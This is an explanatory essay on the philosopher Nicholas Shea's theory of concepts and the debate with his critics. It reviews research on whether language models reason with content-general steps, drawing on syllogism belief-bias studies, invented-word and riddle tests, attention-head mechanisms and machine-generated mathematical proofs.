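In Shea's account, concepts have to link two different kinds of representation. In a map, a relation between marks represents a particular relation in the world. If closely spaced contour lines mean a steep slope, their spacing can't also mean something else. Predication, the joining of a subject to a predicate as in "that orange is round", has no such restriction. Shea thinks this joining probably doesn't represent a relation at all. If it stood for a relation of "having" a property, something else would have to join that relation to the orange and its roundness, and so on without end, a problem philosophers call Bradley's regress.

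In *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, the philosophers Heemskerk and Piccinini reply that predication works like a map. The link between "that orange" and "is round" corresponds to whatever connects the orange with its roundness, which they leave to metaphysicians to identify. In their view, formats differ only in how much they restrict what a representation can be about. For example, "inside" applies to fewer pairs of things than "above", and predication is among the least restrictive formats.

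They therefore propose that concepts compress and decompress information. When someone watches or imagines a scene and thinks "the cup is on the table", the concepts keep one aspect of the scene and discard the rest. When someone hears the sentence, the concepts prompt the mind to generate a scene with details that the sentence left out. Discarding detail would explain why concepts combine so freely, since they contain less that could conflict. The proposal would also make the link between thought and simulation less mysterious.

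Shea replied in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface* in November 2025. He accepted that "that orange is round" is true exactly when the orange is round, but argued that being neutral about the metaphysics means allowing that there may be no relation there to represent. He also agreed that compression matters, but distinguished compressing the things related from compressing the relation. If a rat's brain uses joint activity of place cells to represent nearness, simplifying its representations of places won't enable joint activity to represent anything but nearness.

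Shea thinks compressing the relation is more promising. A system that detects bumping, hitting, throwing and pushing might come to represent what they have in common, which is causing something by visible contact, and later causation in general. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp had suggested to him that predication itself could have developed this way, if a method of combining representations that first stood for causation gradually loosened. Shea allowed that this was possible in principle. Even if one kind of representation grew out of the other, the two differ greatly in what they can do.

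### Infants, other animals and machines

Shea discussed infants, other animals and machines on the Stanford Psychology Podcast, and has also written about them. Much research on whether animals have concepts uses "concept" broadly, for any representation that sorts things into categories. Shea reserves the word for representations that a thinker can freely recombine in deliberate thought. Infants already hear speech sounds as belonging to categories, but Shea notes in the earlier paper that perceptual categories don't by themselves provide representations that can be recombined in this way.

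Shea thinks that content-specific steps are everywhere in the animal kingdom and probably evolved first. Desert ants keep track of the angles and distances they travel and can head straight back to the nest after a winding journey. Some animals also use simulation, planning what to do by running their perceptual and motor systems in advance. But he regards complex forward planning and elaborate theoretical inference as "undoubtedly unique to humans".

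It is less clear where the human capacity for general steps comes from. Catarina Dutilh Novaes has argued that people learn deductive reasoning from one another, whereas Dehaene and colleagues found signs of fairly general computation across cultures. In the symposium, the philosopher Eric Margolis suggested that the brain's language system may be what allows concepts to combine so freely. Shea called this a key issue and left it open, but pointed out that some of the tasks Dehaene and colleagues reviewed, such as remembering a sequence of positions around an octagon, may not draw on language.

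Machines developed in the opposite order to animals. Digital computers used general logical steps from the start, and practical applications came to rely widely on content-specific steps only in the last decade or so, with powerful deep networks. Shea holds that either type of machine could in principle do both kinds of computation. The 2021 paper mentioned early signs of this in transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, where some components seemed to pick out the object of a sentence whatever the sentence was about. Shea considers it an empirical question whether the processes inside a particular network include general steps.

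## Whether language models now have what Shea says was missing

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea discusses language models from 2022 and 2023, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. Shea treats them as deep networks that rely on learned responses, or "if-then" dispositions, and have taken this approach further than almost anyone expected. Shea recalls Jerry Fodor's complaint in 2000 that nobody had a machine that could summarise texts or translate everyday English into everyday Italian. Networks now do both, and Shea concludes that statistical generalisation is much more powerful than people used to think.

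Language models deal with context by treating it as more input. PaLM could explain a joke about someone who changes a flight to miss a stepfather's poetry reading, but its prompt also contained two other jokes with explanations. Shea thinks this approach must eventually fail, because of Gallistel and King's argument about the number of possible histories. He notes that in 2023 GPT-4 was still poor at tasks that need a long memory, such as writing a novel with a coherent plot. Adding a record of past events doesn't solve the problem if the program just pastes entries from it into the prompt, because the entries are then extra context for the same learned responses. Park and colleagues used this method in 2023 with a group of simulated characters.

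General reasoning would let a system handle even situations unlike anything in its training. Shea's example is Einstein, who imagined chasing a beam of light at the speed of light and inferred that he should see a stationary electromagnetic field.

Shea is cautious about whether language models can reason in this way. He writes that they "may not use broadly-logical reasoning in their internal processes", but that they can approximate or display it in their outputs, especially with the right prompt. For the first claim he cites a 2021 study by Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick, which predates GPT-4 and PaLM. He also describes work by Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2023), who improved a model's performance by alternating two kinds of prompt. One encouraged the model to rely on its learned sense of what was relevant, and the other to draw logical inferences from the results. Shea saw this as an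 example of the division of labour he finds in human thought.

### Fisher's commentary and Shea's reply

In *Distinctively Human*, posted on 12 November 2025 as part of the Brains Blog symposium on the book, the philosopher Sarah Fisher used Shea's account to ask whether language models have concepts. A person's concept of lavender gives access to the look and smell of the plant, the movements of picking it, and perhaps a feeling of nostalgia. Someone deciding whether to plant lavender by the front door can imagine the bees humming there each morning. ChatGPT answers the same question with a helpful list of pros and cons. Fisher argues that it can't have used a concept of lavender to do this, because a system that can't see, smell or pick lavender can't simulate doing so either.

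Fisher adds that language models seem to have no long-term memory for storing facts about lavender. Each time, they generate a new probable continuation of the text, which states facts only because human writing does. She concludes that language models fail the "plug-and-play" test for having concepts. She leaves open whether they share the other half of human thinking, the ability to reason abstractly.

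Shea replied on 14 November. He agreed that language models lack many of the systems people use for simulation and so can't simulate as people do. But developers may add some of these systems, and it isn't obvious what counts as having one. A model trained only on text may learn which colours resemble which. If so, Shea suggests, it might already have a specialised representation of colour in which it could run simulations. Models can also take pictures and video as input, and one connected to a robot might count as using knowledge of movement.

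Shea regards "concept" as a theoretical term that people can define in different ways, and he did not insist that a system must pass the plug-and-play test to have concepts. A demanding definition would require everything he describes in human thinking, including working memory, a shared space for simulation and control over one's own attention. A less demanding one might require only the ability to combine representations freely, and would cover young children, computational systems and perhaps some animals. But meeting that definition would not by itself make a system good at the kinds of inference the book describes.

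Under either definition, Shea sees a "deep difference" between people and current chatbots because chatbots don't combine general reasoning with specialised simulation. He is unsure whether machines will soon be able to fit different kinds of representation together into one picture of a situation, or whether that is far beyond them.

Shea did not respond directly to Fisher's point about memory. On the view in his book, a model does have information about lavender, but as dispositions to respond rather than separate memories. His reply also left open whether language models reason abstractly. Fisher had called their workings a black box, and Shea wrote that research into the mechanisms of trained networks is "in its infancy".

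### Two explanations of the same answers

A language model may give good answers by imitating general reasoning with a very large stock of content-specific steps. Shea says GPT-4 has 1.7 trillion adjustable parameters, and its training text contained arguments on almost every subject. Its learned links could cover whole families of cases, unlike the narrow link from "dog" to "barks", and a long prompt could select among them. Such a model would reason well about familiar subjects and fairly well about new mixtures of them, so its success would not be evidence that it uses general steps. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" (Bender and colleagues, 2021) or engines of "approximate retrieval" (Wu and colleagues, 2023) have something close to this in mind, though they don't use Shea's terms.

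The rival explanation is that training has produced steps that work on any content. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* and contrast it with both of those descriptions. In a variant of this view, the general steps occur in the text a model writes before it answers. Each line becomes part of the model's next input, so the text can keep premises available, much as working memory does for a person. In his reply to Fisher, Shea cites a forthcoming chapter by the philosopher Cameron Buckner on language models and inner speech, and suggests that language may be a crucial resource for building more human-like systems.

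Shea doesn't fully accept either explanation. His 2024 remark about internal processes is closer to the first, and his remark about outputs is closer to the version of the second that involves written reasoning.

Three observations could help to decide whether a model's steps are general. The model should do as well with invented words as with familiar ones, and it should judge an argument equally well whether or not the conclusion is believable. Researchers should also find a mechanism inside it that assigns arbitrary items to roles, so that changing the assignment changes the answer. A model that falls short on the first two might still have general steps, because people fall short too. Evans and colleagues showed in 1983 that people often accept an invalid argument when they find its conclusion plausible. Shea also treats generality as a matter of degree, so we should expect some mixed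 results.

### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

The argument "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid as long as canines exist, but its conclusion is absurd. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 arguments of this kind. They covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical syllogistic logic and used ten sets of related terms, such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half the arguments had believable conclusions. The researchers asked ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families to judge whether each argument was valid, either immediately or after writing out their reasoning. They measured the effect of believability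 as

CE = ½[(A₁ − A₂) + (A₃ − A₄)],

where A₁ and A₂ are a model's accuracy on valid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and A₃ and A₄ are its accuracy on invalid arguments with unbelievable and believable ones. A model whose judgements depended only on logical form would score 0, and one that went entirely by believability would score 1.

| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate answer | Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate answer | Qwen3-14B, written reasoning |
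|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Content effect (CE) | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.21 | under 0.02 |

When they answered immediately, both models rejected nearly two-fifths of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Written reasoning removed most of the bias.

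Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for its cause inside the models. They subtracted a model's average internal activity just before it answered "invalid" from the average just before it answered "valid", which gave a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction the same way for judging single statements true or false. In the two models in the table, the similarity between these directions was between 0.48 and 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. For two unrelated judgements, it was never above 0.13. Pushing a model's activity along the true–false direction could also change its answer about whether an argument was valid. The models therefore represent validity, but in a way that overlaps with how they represent truth. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that this is because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises.

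Across the ten models, writing out the reasoning greatly reduced the bias but did not significantly change the similarity between the two directions. This gives some support to the idea that writing out the reasoning lets the network do something it can't do as well in one go. The evidence is limited because the researchers examined only the network's activity just before the answer, not the activity that produced the written steps. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than Shea's figure for GPT-4.

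Written reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were told to reason step by step and ignore whether the statements were realistic. Their reasoning frequently showed the same bias as their immediate answers. In one case, a model treated the fact that birds aren't cows as relevant to whether an argument was valid. Text that looks like a logical derivation may therefore just lead to the answer the model's learned associations already favoured.

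A mixture of general and specific processes could explain these results. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition that penalises this bias, cites a 2025 study that found a three-stage mechanism for syllogisms inside language models. According to the study, other components that encode beliefs about the world can interfere with this mechanism. If the study is right, a model can have a fairly general procedure for syllogisms and still give wrong answers because of the argument's subject.

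### Invented words and altered riddles

*DecompSR* (2025) tested two OpenAI models on problems about the relative positions of things, first in English and then in an invented language. The prompt gave five examples, each in both languages, but no direct translations of the words. On one-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% in English to 37% in the invented language, and on two-step problems from 60% to 14%. For o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, accuracy fell from 99% to 51% and from 83% to 38%.

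These are large drops, and a purely general reasoner that knew the words would not show them. But the models had to learn the words from a handful of examples, so some errors may come from misunderstanding the language rather than from faulty reasoning. The wug inference is easier to understand because "all" keeps its usual meaning.

Riddles offer a test in plain English. In one old riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash that kills the father. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Suppose instead that the father survives and is the surgeon. The story now has no trick, but a system that responds to its resemblance to the original may still answer "his mother".

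*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compared models' answers to riddles with and without a trick. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98.8% of the riddles with a trick but only 30.1% of those without one, where it often still looked for a trick. This is the kind of mistake that a stock of content-specific steps would produce. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.8% and 91.1%, so not all language models have this weakness. The mistake also seems to be in choosing how to approach the problem, so even a system that could follow any rule perfectly would make it if its sense of what was relevant came from the original riddles.

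### How a network can handle arbitrary items

Yang and colleagues examined the mechanism directly in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. They gave it short sequences of randomly chosen words, such as "lamp river lamp" and "cloud spoon cloud", followed by an incomplete one, "chair green". The answer is "chair", because the examples follow the pattern ABA. Other problems used the pattern ABB. The model completed 95% of the sequences correctly, even though associations between the words could not help.

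The researchers traced this ability to attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. Heads in the early layers compare the words within each example and mark the last one as playing role A or role B. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next. Later heads find the word in the new example that plays that role, and the model outputs it.

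Yang and colleagues tested this account with pairs of prompts in which the same word played role A in one and role B in the other. When they copied the activity of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that fitted the copied role. As they disabled these heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero, whereas disabling other heads in the same layers had a comparable effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

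This is good evidence of a step that doesn't depend on what the words mean, and it goes beyond the early signs that Shea mentioned in 2021. But completing an ABA pattern is much simpler than drawing conclusions from premises that use "all" and "if", though both require recognising the same item when it appears again. The researchers also traced the mechanism only on problems that the model got right. The heads retained some information about the particular words, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this information may explain why content affects reasoning in language models, and perhaps in people.

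Success on such a task doesn't prove that the mechanism is there. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, showed this by training small networks from scratch on the same two patterns. In some training sets, half the words appeared only in role A and half only in role B, so a network could identify the pattern just by learning which words were which. These networks reached almost perfect accuracy on new problems of the same kind. Li and Webb then altered a network's activity z at the last word of the example,

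z ← z − e_A + e_B,

where e_A and e_B are the average activities for the two roles, and counted how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer. The switch occurred in 98% of cases when any word could play either role in training, but in almost none when every word had a fixed role. Of the networks trained on a vocabulary of only 100 words, those that had learned fixed roles also failed when the researchers swapped the roles.

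More varied training made the mechanism more likely. With a 100-word vocabulary, the switch rate when the networks first mastered the task was 5% with two patterns and 95% with ten. Some networks that began with a statistical shortcut developed the mechanism after much longer training.

Li and Webb also trained a plain multilayer network, without attention or a separate memory, and it switched every time. This network would count as basic by Shea's definition, so the result is a problem for the idea that basic networks learn only content-specific steps. What such networks lack may depend more on their training data than on their design. However, the networks were small, the task was artificial, and Li and Webb do not yet know how the plain network implements the mechanism. Their transformers reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found in Llama.

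Other work also suggests this. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer learned to keep track of variables, which is necessary to work out y from "x = 7; y = x". It used its internal activity as a memory with addresses, although nobody had built in such a memory. But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes large models as using several kinds of mechanism in parallel, and counts this as a difference from human thinkers. Finding a general mechanism in one task is therefore weak evidence about how the same model handles another.

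### New mathematical proofs

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that Lean can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, whatever the symbols stand for.

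These results rule out some accounts of what language models can't do. A model that could only repeat arguments from its training data would not have solved open problems, and small errors don't always build up until a model's long argument becomes worthless. The steps in a formal proof are also content-general in Shea's sense, so a model that produced one has done more than write text that sounds logical.

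But Lean checks only the finished proof, and the same proof could be produced in different ways. A model might find a proof about prime numbers by applying rules that it could apply to any subject. It might also have absorbed so much number theory that each line suggests a good next line about primes, much as an experienced mathematician has hunches in one field and none in another. A system could even generate many faulty attempts and keep the one that Lean accepts, in which case much of the logic would come from the checker. Telling the two kinds of step apart would require changing the subject matter, and a single proof has only one subject.

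The proofs also have little bearing on the difference Shea emphasised in his reply to Fisher, because a formal proof can be correct without any simulation of sights, movements or feelings.

Researchers could learn more by giving the model a comparable unsolved problem, with the familiar terms replaced by invented words that are defined for it, and seeing whether it did as well. They could also alter the internal activity that assigns an object to its role in an argument, as Li and Webb did with their small networks, and see whether the next step changed to match. Outside researchers could not run the second test in October, because it requires access to the model's internal activity and OpenAI had not released the model.
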